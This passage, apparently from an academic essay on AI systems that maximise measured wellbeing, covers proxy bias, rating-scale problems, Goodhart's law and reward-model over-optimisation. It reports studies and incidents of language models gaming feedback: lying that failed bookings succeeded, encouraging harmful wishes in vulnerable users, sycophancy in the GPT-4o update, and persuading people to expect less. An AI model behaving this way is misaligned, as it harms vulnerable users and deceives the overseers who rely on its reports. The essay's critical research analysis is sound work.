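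*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a way to find the least biased prediction target before training a full algorithm. The method needed only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to compare total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions. It helps only if at least one of these targets is a reasonable measure of need.

More data can make a biased proxy worse, which is a problem for Hendrycks's hope that AI systems will predict welfare from large amounts of data. If two patients had the same healthcare costs last year and one lives far from any hospital, that patient was probably sicker, because it takes a more serious illness to produce the same spending when care is hard to reach. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted spending and has data on where they live will correctly predict lower spending for the distant patient next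 year, and so give them lower priority even though they need more care.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when adding information makes predictions of the true outcome worse. In the simplest case, this happens when, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, the added information is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Their main example is an algorithm that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Compared with someone elsewhere who has the same arrest record, a person from a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but may have committed fewer crimes. If the proxy differed from the true outcome only by random noise, extra information would generally help.

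Service records can also miss people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will use homelessness services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The records leave out people who sleep on friends' sofas, in cars or on the street without contacting a service. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, particularly in winter, so the model's designers counted service use over a full year. In warmer places, more people are missing from the data. If a family became homeless again and lived in its car without contacting a service, a system that minimised recorded returns to homelessness would count the family as a success.

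### Whether the steps on a survey scale are equal

Asking people how satisfied they are avoids some of these problems, because poor people can answer without spending anything. Respondents often give a number from 0 to 10, and adding up their answers assumes that each step represents the same amount of wellbeing.

In surveys that ask people to rate their wellbeing, an 8 is better than a 7, but the answers don't show by how much. In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that almost any finding from these surveys can be reversed by treating some steps on the scale as larger than others. For example, one programme might raise a poor person's answer from 3 to 5, while another raises a richer person's from 7 to 8. The poor person gains more if all the steps are equal, but the richer person gains more if the step from 7 to 8 is larger than the two lower steps combined.

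Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2023 with a condition under which a finding cannot be reversed. If a policy reduces the share of people at or below every point on the scale, average wellbeing rises whatever the size of the steps between points. A reversal is possible only if the policy reduces that share at some points and increases it at others.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, then asked how uneven the steps are. In 2026 they added a survey in which 1,127 adults in the US and UK placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart the answers felt. They scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. The average score was about 0.17. Three other methods gave similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height on a scale with their actual height.

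Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but a score of 0.17 on an 11-point scale means that a typical step is about 50% larger or smaller than the average step.

They also repeated the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contain more than 28,000 estimates. Plausibly uneven spacing could reverse the direction of about 25 per cent of the results, and unlimited unevenness could reverse about 60 per cent. Very precise results mostly kept their direction. But the relative size of two effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, changed substantially even with plausibly uneven spacing.

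A welfare-maximising system relies heavily on the relative sizes of the steps between scores. In the example of the two programmes, the ranking reverses if the step from 7 to 8 is 38 per cent larger than average and the steps from 3 to 5 are each 31 per cent smaller. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, the unevenness of this spacing is only 0.06, about a third of what they found in the average person. If people stretch different parts of the scale, some of the errors will cancel out across thousands of answers, but they would not cancel out in a system that compares individuals.

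Uneven steps could also distort estimates of η from happiness surveys. If steps near the top of the scale represent more wellbeing than those near the bottom, the surveys understate how much rich people gain from extra income, and the estimate of η is too high.

### Whether people use the scale alike

Even if the steps on the scale are equal for each person, one person's 6 may be the same level of wellbeing as another's 8. A constant difference like this doesn't affect a plain sum of gains, but it does affect rules that favour the worst off. Hendrycks's textbook describes a "grouch" who always gives a low rating despite suffering no real hardship. Maximin would keep directing help to the grouch. A system that maximises the plain sum would do so only if the help raised the grouch's rating more than it would raise other people's.

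The sum can be distorted when people use different widths of the scale. If one person answers only between 4 and 6 while another uses the full range from 0 to 10, the same improvement may look five times as large for the second person. In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues studied this with questions that should have the same answer for everyone. They found substantial differences in how people use scales, some of them related to demographic characteristics.

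Education may also affect how accurately surveys measure wellbeing. *The econometrics of happiness* (2018) argues that people who are less comfortable with numbers answer life-satisfaction questions differently, which biases estimates of how income and education affect wellbeing. For example, someone who rounds every answer to 0, 5 or 10 will say 5 both before and after a change that would move a more precise person's answer from 4 to 6.

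A system could instead use a language model to predict how satisfied people are. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared such predictions with survey data from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The models made people's life satisfaction look much more alike than it was, though they largely preserved its relationship with social and economic position. If a model shrinks everyone's gains by the same proportion, the option with the highest total stays the same. But a person who is far less happy than others in similar circumstances may look typical, and a rule that gives extra weight to the worst off would give that person too little weight.

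A model trained to be accurate on average can still measure some groups' wellbeing badly. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that when a model can't be right about everyone, choosing a model also means choosing whose outcomes it will get right. If the usual signs of wellbeing mean something different in a group that makes up 2 per cent of the data, a model can be wrong about nearly everyone in that group and still have excellent average accuracy.

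### Adaptation to hardship

Sen argued that people who live with deprivation for a long time often learn to suppress their desires and take pleasure in small things, so measures of happiness or desire make their lives look better than they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any widows did, even though widows were a particularly deprived group.

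The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as unjust. A programme like that could lower reported satisfaction while helping people demand better conditions.

When a system simply adds up people's wellbeing scores, adaptation does the most damage by hiding gains. Suppose a woman who walks an hour a day for dirty water rates her life at 6. A year after her village gets a well, she has got used to it and still answers 6. The system records no benefit from the well and sends the next one to people whose answers changed more.

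Whether the survey is wrong depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the woman really feels no better, her answer is accurate. If health and free time are good for her regardless of how she feels, the survey misses a large improvement. Better survey questions can't settle this, so the system's designers have to choose a theory of wellbeing, and their choice will affect who gets the wells.

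### Choices and clicks

A system could observe what people choose instead of asking them. Hendrycks's textbook distinguishes revealed preferences, shown by people's actions, from stated preferences and from the idealised preferences people would have if fully informed. Someone may say they want to eat healthily, never do so, and wish they had once they learn how their diet has harmed their health. A system that relied only on this person's actions would rate unhealthy food as best for them, although their stated and idealised preferences both favour healthy food.

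For online services, the easiest choice to record is how long people keep using them. By that measure, someone who scrolls for three hours out of habit appears to benefit far more than someone who finds the address of a food bank in two minutes and leaves, and people who rarely go online hardly count.

Choices also depend on what people can afford. A person who skips a prescription because it costs too much leaves the same record as one who doesn't need it. If the system treats both as having little use for medicine, it repeats the error of measuring benefit by willingness to pay, even though its data contain no prices.

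Applications for help can be misleading too. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that uses past results to choose which students get extra help with an exam. When places are limited, students compete for them, which favours those who are better at appearing qualified. Others may turn down a place for reasons the school never learns. The school would then know least about students who could have benefited but didn't know how to apply or couldn't attend.

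### How an error moves resources

On the logarithmic curve, Dora got 60 of the 90 units and Emil got 30, because his conversion rate was half of hers. Now suppose that Emil's conversion rate is really the same as Dora's, but the data record only half of his gain. The system still gives him 30 units when each should get 45, so the measurement error moves 15 units from Emil to Dora.

The table shows how many units Emil gets for different sizes of error. Without any error, he would always get 45.

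| Share of Emil's gains in the data | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40.3 | 42.6 | 43.5 |
| 75% | 32.4 | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 |

Measurement errors, like real differences in conversion rates, reduce Emil's share less when η is high. With η at 1.61, he still gets more than a quarter of the units when the data leave out three quarters of his benefit. If the system also underestimates η, the error reduces his share much more.

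More data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. A person who gains half as much as others and reports all of it produces the same numbers as a person who gains as much as others and reports half of it. A million such observations would be strong evidence that Emil's recorded gains are low, but they wouldn't show whether he gains less or under-reports what he gains.

If the system treats low benefit and low reporting as equally likely, Emil's expected conversion rate is 1.5 and Dora's is 2. It then maximises the expected total by giving Dora about 51 units and Emil about 39. A system that treats recorded gains as actual gains gives Emil 30. When the measure is service use, the error can also reinforce itself, because people who get less care this year will have lower spending in next year's records.

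### Rescaling everyone from 0 to 1

One proposed remedy is to set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. This removes the error in Emil's case, because doubling or halving all of someone's recorded gains then has no effect. But it also removes real differences between people. If Emil truly gains half as much as Dora, rescaling still treats them as equal, and total wellbeing ends up lower than it could be.

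It can change which option wins, as the town with three residents shows. The table rescales the wellbeing levels of Ana, Ben and Cara.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| Education programme | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Green park | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Rescaling changes the option with the highest total from the park to the clinic. Cara's original figures ranged over 6 points and Ben's over 2, so each of Ben's points now counts three times as much as each of hers. That is right if Ben understates his feelings, but wrong if he cares less about the decision than Cara does.

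The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the committee adds a car park that would leave Ana at 5, Ben at 0 and Cara at 5. Ben's range grows from 2 points to 8, so the differences between his other options count for less. The education programme now comes first with 1.92, ahead of the park with 1.88 and the clinic with 1.60. Whoever lists the options could therefore influence the outcome by adding a project with no chance of winning.

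In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) describe another problem that arises when a person's curve reflects how cautious they are about risk. Some versions of rescaling set the worst outcome at 0 and the poverty line at 1. A very cautious person's curve rises steeply at first and is almost flat by the poverty line. That person can therefore have lower priority for extra money when just below the line than a less cautious person just above it.

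One proposal is to measure wellbeing on a scale that treats everyone at the poverty line as equally well off and as gaining equally from an extra dollar. If everyone dislikes risk, anyone below the line then gains more from a dollar than anyone above it. A system using this scale would bring everyone up to the line before letting anyone go beyond it, as long as there was enough to share. This keeps poor people's gains from being under-recorded, but somebody has to decide where the line goes. The scale also ignores real differences between people at the line, such as the extra needs that would make a disabled person gain more than others from the same dollar.

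### Calibration questions, objective indicators and combined measures

Researchers can keep the rating scale and use calibration questions to correct for differences in how people use it. Everyone rates the same thing, such as the life of a person in a short description, and researchers use the differences to adjust people's ratings of their own lives. If one person's ratings of several descriptions vary half as much as another's, researchers can stretch the first person's ratings of their own life to compensate. The questions take up survey time, and the correction works only if each person uses the scale in the same way for the descriptions and for themselves.

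People adapt to their circumstances, which makes their answers harder to interpret. A woman who has never had clean water might rate a life without it at 7, while people in the nearest city rate it at 3. She may use the scale differently from them, or she may think such a life is quite good. Adjusting her answers to match their scale would correct a misunderstanding in the first case but overrule her opinion in the second.

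Objective indicators such as weight, blood pressure and survival don't depend on how people use a rating scale. *RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical AI systems before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must be independent of the outcome the system learned to predict, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the system's own data pipeline. Nurses' ratings of how ill patients are can meet these conditions, as can deaths after discharge when they come from separate records. If a system looks fair on one measure and unfair on another, developers should obtain an independent measure under the framework, but the conflict doesn't automatically stop the system's use.

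Indicators such as survival and blood pressure cost money to collect and cover only part of a life. A system that relied on them would assign little value to treating loneliness or chronic pain. It would also miss people who never see a nurse.

Using several measures together helps most when their errors have different causes. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) treats reported life satisfaction as an imperfect measure and adds a questionnaire about recent distress. The correlation between the two was −0.45, so people with more distress tended to be less satisfied, but each measure captured much that the other did not. However, the same person answers both, so someone who has learned not to complain may understate their hardship on both. A blood test would not share that error.

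Someone must also decide how much weight each measure gets. Evidence from Mexico's PROGRESA programme shows that moving weight from schooling to health can change which households come first. Before combining the measures, designers can check whether the measures agree about a particular group. If Emil's survey answers show half of Dora's gain, but his health and his children's school attendance improve as much as hers, he is more likely to be under-reporting his gain than to be gaining less, and his share should move from 30 back towards 45.

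## What happens when a system optimises the measure

A measure that tracks wellbeing closely can stop doing so once a system starts optimising the measure. People usually report higher satisfaction because they have found work, recovered from an illness or moved somewhere better, so higher scores usually mean better lives. A system that aims to raise the scores will also consider actions that nobody had much reason to take before, some of which raise scores without improving anyone's life. For example, it could interview people on the day a payment arrives or persuade them to expect less.

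### Why a wider search can give a worse result

Suppose a system picks the programme with the highest score, and each score is the programme's real benefit plus a random error that is typically just as large. On average, half of the winning score is error, but the winner's real benefit still grows as the system compares more programmes. Now suppose one programme in every 1,000 has no real benefit but scores 10, because its staff coach people on how to answer. The table gives average results on the same scale, where 1 is the typical variation in real benefit between programmes (one standard deviation).

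| Programmes compared | Real benefit, random errors only | Score, with coaching | Real benefit, with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.3 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 8.0 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

A system rarely finds coaching when it compares 10 programmes, but almost always does when it compares 10,000. Score and benefit rise together up to 100 programmes, so tests of a weaker system would have made the measure look sound. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

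### Goods and people missing from the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens when a measure leaves something out. They make these assumptions:

- People care about several goods, and more of any of them makes life better.
- Every good uses up limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- Each good has a minimum that it can't fall below.
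- The measure includes only some of the goods and rises with each of those.
- The system raises the measure as far as it will go, and nobody changes the measure along the way.

If this process settles, every good missing from the measure ends up at its minimum. If a missing good were still above its minimum, the system could raise its score by cutting that good slightly and using the resources to produce more of a good in the measure, so the process would not have settled.

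The minimum might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the result is bad. Loosely, the condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. When this holds and a good left out of the measure can fall far enough, the system will eventually push people's overall wellbeing below any given level.

Diminishing returns help to create this condition. Because of them, maximising total wellbeing favours the poor, but they also make an incomplete measure more harmful. The system keeps adding to the measured goods even when more of them hardly helps, and it takes from unmeasured goods, whose loss does more harm as they become scarcer.

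One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the measure includes only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the system gets about 7.1 of each of those two and zero of the others, so the total drops to 14.1.

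The same reasoning applies if the "goods" are different people's wellbeing and the measure leaves out some people's. On the logarithmic curve, Emil still got 18 of the 90 units when the data recorded only a quarter of his gains. If the data record none of them, he gets nothing, however much he needs the next unit.

When the measure leaves out a good, the people who can't replace it are likely to lose most. If a city's measure leaves out air quality and the air gets worse, richer residents can move or buy air filters, which poorer residents may not be able to afford. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it treats everyone's interests as one total.

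A system can also do harm if its measure includes the wrong thing. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* warns against treating gross domestic product as the goal, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can do harm. In its idealised example, a system can stay at a useful intermediate step or go on to the real goal, after which it must wait a long time for any more reward. If the system values the intermediate step at just a twentieth of the goal, it stays there for good. A system that counted income as slightly valuable in itself might likewise keep accumulating money that it should spend on people.

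The theorem's assumptions are strong. Some goods support each other. For example, a system that maximises output has a reason to keep workers healthy as long as healthier workers produce more. But this protects only people whose health affects output, which leaves out many old or seriously disabled people.

In one of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer, the system would keep every good outside the measure at its current level, so any rise in the measure would be a real improvement. But the system would need to monitor a long list of goods that its designers failed to write down.

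People could also update the measure regularly. This doesn't help if the system would destroy much of an unmeasured good to raise the score slightly, because the only safe response is to switch it off at once. But if the system doesn't waste resources, people can put in the measure whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, let the system make limited changes, and then choose again. Each round improves things as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. In practice, the people who update the measure also have to notice what is getting worse, which is harder when it affects people they rarely hear from.

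### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, so researchers can study what happens as a language model is trained to score higher on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early experiment.

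Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It produced 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

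For the method that keeps the best answer, the gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d shows how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. (Technically, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two.) The gain is highest at d = α / 2β and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more data made the decline less severe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

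The more recent *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a better idea of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, which fitted the experiments well, the largest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would therefore take about a trillion comparisons. The paper concludes that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

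This could be a problem for small groups, although Aouad and colleagues didn't study them. Suppose a group provides 2 per cent of 300,000 comparisons, and other people's preferences don't help predict theirs. If developers set the limit equal to the logarithm of the total number of comparisons, it will be about 45 per cent looser than the group's 6,000 comparisons justify. The model could then keep improving for most people while getting worse for this group. Both experiments report only an overall gold score, so they can't show whether this happens.

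Retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that more capable agents often get a higher proxy score and a lower true score, but it also includes a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Most of these experiments use a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

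### Changing the report, the feeling or the wish

A system can raise a wellbeing score without improving someone's circumstances by changing what they report, how they feel or what they want.

The simplest way to raise the measure is to change what people report. A service can ask for ratings before problems appear, or hide a mistake until the person has answered. Neither tactic would normally improve anyone's wellbeing, on any theory of wellbeing.

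A system could change how a person feels by producing pleasure or calm directly, for instance with a drug or constant flattery. The person may honestly report feeling better, but their housing, health and work stay the same.

Lowering the expectations of people who have little can be the way to raise measured satisfaction that uses the fewest resources. Suppose Dora has 60 units of goods and Emil has 30, and both expect to have 20. Each person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the amount they have above what they expect, which is 40 units for Dora and 10 for Emil. If a system persuades Emil to expect 10 units instead of 20, his satisfaction score rises by 0.69, while the same change in Dora's expectations raises hers by only 0.22. Raising Emil's score by 0.69 through goods would take 10 more units, so a system that maximises total satisfaction will persuade him instead whenever that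 uses fewer than 10 units.

Diminishing returns therefore lead the system to persuade Emil to expect less, for the same reason they would lead it to give him money. Lowering his expectations also reduces how much money he gets. If Emil and Dora are both used to 20 units, a system dividing all 90 gives each of them 45. Once Emil expects only 10, it gives him 40 and Dora 50.

A hedonist, who thinks wellbeing is pleasure minus pain, can accept that this is an improvement. On this view, if Emil feels better and the feeling lasts, his life is going better, whatever caused it. People already use therapy and meditation to become less attached to things they can't have, and many are glad they did. A hedonist would still object if lower expectations stopped Emil from seeing a doctor about a treatable illness, because the illness would cause him pain later. But the hedonist can't count it as a loss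 in itself that Emil got contentment instead of a better home.

If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, the answer depends on which preferences count. If only current ones do, changing a wish can be as good as fulfilling it. A rule could instead require the system to satisfy the preferences people had before it influenced them, so Emil's wish for a better home would still count. The system would then gain nothing by changing his wish, but it would also get no credit for changes people would welcome, such as losing the desire to smoke. Asking people to approve changes in advance would allow some of these, provided they understood how the system would make them.

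If wellbeing is defined as a list of goods, lowering people's expectations doesn't increase it, except through any pleasure this brings. This definition gives the strongest protection against that shortcut. But the designers have to choose the list, and they may overrule people who have changed their minds for good reasons.

The example with Dora and Emil is only a prediction from a simple model. It fits Sen's observation that deprived people adapt to having little, but it doesn't show that any AI system has lowered poor people's expectations.

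### Training a model on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to manipulate people for good ratings. They took a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations with users played by other language models.

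The conversations covered four situations:

- A user talks about a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs.
- A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks about a political issue.

When all the simulated users gave ratings that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

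Most real users would not reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the personal-problem experiment with a mixture of users. Some were described in ways that made them seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it supported a harmful wish. The others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't explicitly call people gullible.

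Comparing average scores between groups, a common check for bias, would fail here because the people the model harms give it high satisfaction ratings. The vulnerable group would therefore appear to be doing well.

The attempted fixes had limited success. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), which made the model look safer than it was. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model showed no difference from the original on those tests even without the added safety data.

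The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

When it had to write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they show that a reviewer can't rely on a system's own account of why an action helps someone.

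These experiments are direct evidence that training can concentrate harm on a small vulnerable group. They don't show how large that group is among real users, because the researchers decided who was vulnerable and which answers would earn a reward. "Vulnerable" here means easy to influence, which isn't the same as poor or badly off. Williams and colleagues describe their finding as exploiting users' existing ratings rather than changing people's preferences in a lasting way.

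Paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which models trained on human judgements became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

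A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also noted that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. These are the company's early conclusions, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of each change.

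The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with behaviour, even if user metrics looked good.

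*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg that shows the risk to vulnerable people. Someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating their hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI also observed that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But the company's account doesn't break down the effects by type of user, so any claim that the harm fell mainly on vulnerable people is an inference.

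The same caution applies to earlier cases in which chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. Training on feedback could explain this, but so could weaker safety measures or the kinds of people who use those platforms.

### Uncertainty about the objective

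A system could treat its wellbeing score as uncertain evidence instead of the final goal. Developers can train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently, or use a deliberately low estimate of each benefit. Aouad and colleagues note that both methods can reduce over-optimisation, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists uncertainty estimates among the main approaches to the problem. But several models trained on the same misleading ratings can still make the same mistake.

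Cautious estimates can also disadvantage groups about which there is little data. Suppose a system is choosing between a programme for a well-studied group, with an estimated benefit of 10 and a standard error of 1, and one for a rarely studied group, with an estimated benefit of 12 and a standard error of 4. If the system subtracts one standard error from each estimate, the scores become 9 and 8, and the rarely studied group loses the programme despite its higher estimated benefit. It would be better to collect more data about that group before deciding.

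### Limits on optimisation

Developers can stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. Both methods require someone to know when further optimisation starts to make real outcomes worse, and that takes a better measure than the one the system optimises. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour after only a few rounds of training, so stopping early may not prevent it.

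*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the theoretical case for limiting capability as well. It models a system that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Unless its designers can specify almost everything they care about, a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. With the right limit on its capability, the system avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

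A system that accepts a lower total can sometimes protect a minority. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study systems that narrow people's options before they choose. The system that produces the highest total wellbeing never randomises which options it offers, but in some cases only a system that randomises can make every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone.

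Suppose 70 per cent of people want one film and 30 per cent want another, and each person searching alone finds the film they want 40 per cent of the time. A system that can recommend only one film maximises the total by always showing the majority's, so the minority never gets theirs. If it shows the majority's film 55 per cent of the time and the minority's 45 per cent, both groups do better than they would alone, but the share of people who get the film they want falls from 70 to 52 per cent.

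Limits weaken Hendrycks's claim, though, because a system that has to stay close to current practice will also stay close to the current distribution of resources. The tighter the limit, the less the system could reduce inequality, even if its measure were perfect.

### Independent checks on outcomes

Developers can compare the score with evidence that the system wasn't trained on and can't easily influence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tests with deliberately difficult prompts and human judgements kept out of training. For a system that maximises wellbeing, useful checks could include health examinations, or interviews by a separate team several months later.

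Even an accurate check can need a very large trial to detect harm to a small group. Suppose a system lowers wellbeing by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for 2 per cent of users and leaves everyone else unaffected. Average wellbeing then falls by 0.04 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2, a trial would need about 39,000 people with the system and 39,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial of only the affected users would need about 16 in each group.

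Checks should therefore include extra people from groups that the system might exploit. Evaluators won't always know which groups those are, so they also need to look closely at individual conversations and decisions. Someone must be able to stop a release based on what the evaluators find. At OpenAI, a few testers noticed a problem, but the company went ahead with the release.

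## Who is counted: future people, animals and digital minds

A system that adds up wellbeing needs a list of whose wellbeing to count. Earlier calculations kept that list fixed, but many decisions change it. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley gives the example of software that helps allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. The software has to trade off how long patients live, how well they live and whether they can have children.

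The number of people counted can affect total wellbeing far more than how resources are divided. Suppose Dora and Emil share 90 units, and each person's wellbeing equals the natural logarithm of their units. A life on 1 unit is neutral, meaning neither good nor bad for the person living it. Moving from a 60–30 division to equal shares raises the total from 7.50 to 7.61. If 33 people shared the 90 units equally instead, each would have about 2.7 units and a wellbeing of 1.0, and the total would be 33.1. The Gini coefficient is 0 in both equal divisions, but everyone in the larger group is poor.

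Diminishing returns are responsible for this too. A new person's first few units add more wellbeing than Dora's last few, so the system has the same reason to create people as it has to help the poor. On the logarithmic curve, the total is highest when everyone has 2.72 times the neutral amount, however much there is to share. At η = 1.61 the figure is 2.2 times. (The calculation leaves out what new people would produce and what it costs to raise them.)

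### Total and average wellbeing

A system could maximise average wellbeing instead. Thirty people with a wellbeing of 3 each have a higher total than ten people with 8 each (90 against 80) but a much lower average, so this system would favour the smaller group.

But the average can also rise when someone dies. If three people have a wellbeing of 9, 9 and 3, the average is 7. If the person at 3 dies, the average rises to 9, while the total falls from 21 to 18. Measured inequality also falls, with the Gini coefficient dropping from 0.19 to 0. A system that maximises the average at each moment would therefore have a reason to let the worst-off person die.

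Averaging lifetime wellbeing over everyone who ever lives removes most of this problem, because people still count after they die and an early death usually lowers their lifetime wellbeing. The system would still have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone whose life would be good but below average. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) points out that the average can even favour adding a life that is worse than neutral. If two people are at −10, adding a third at −4 raises the average to −8. The value of a new life also depends on how well off everyone else is, including long-dead people whom it can't affect.

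Blackorby and colleagues prefer to subtract a fixed critical level, α, from each person's wellbeing before adding:

W = (w1 − α) + (w2 − α) + ... + (wn − α).

A new life then improves the outcome only if its wellbeing is above α. Any α above 0.5 puts the ten people at 8 ahead of the thirty at 3. But if α is 2, adding ten people at 1, whose lives are worth living, lowers the score by 10, while adding one person at −5 lowers it by only 7, so a system choosing between these options would create the miserable person.

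When the population can change, the total also depends on where zero sits on the scale. If every score in the example is one point too high, the true totals are 60 for the thirty people and 70 for the ten, and the ranking reverses. A survey in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10 doesn't show which rating represents a neutral life. A system that adds up the raw ratings treats 0 as neutral, so it can never count adding a person as a loss unless someone else is made worse off.

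### The repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a larger population whose lives are all barely worth living but whose total wellbeing is higher. For example, ten people with a wellbeing of 8 each have a total of 80, while 801 people at 0.1 each have 80.1. Parfit called this implication of maximising total wellbeing the repugnant conclusion.

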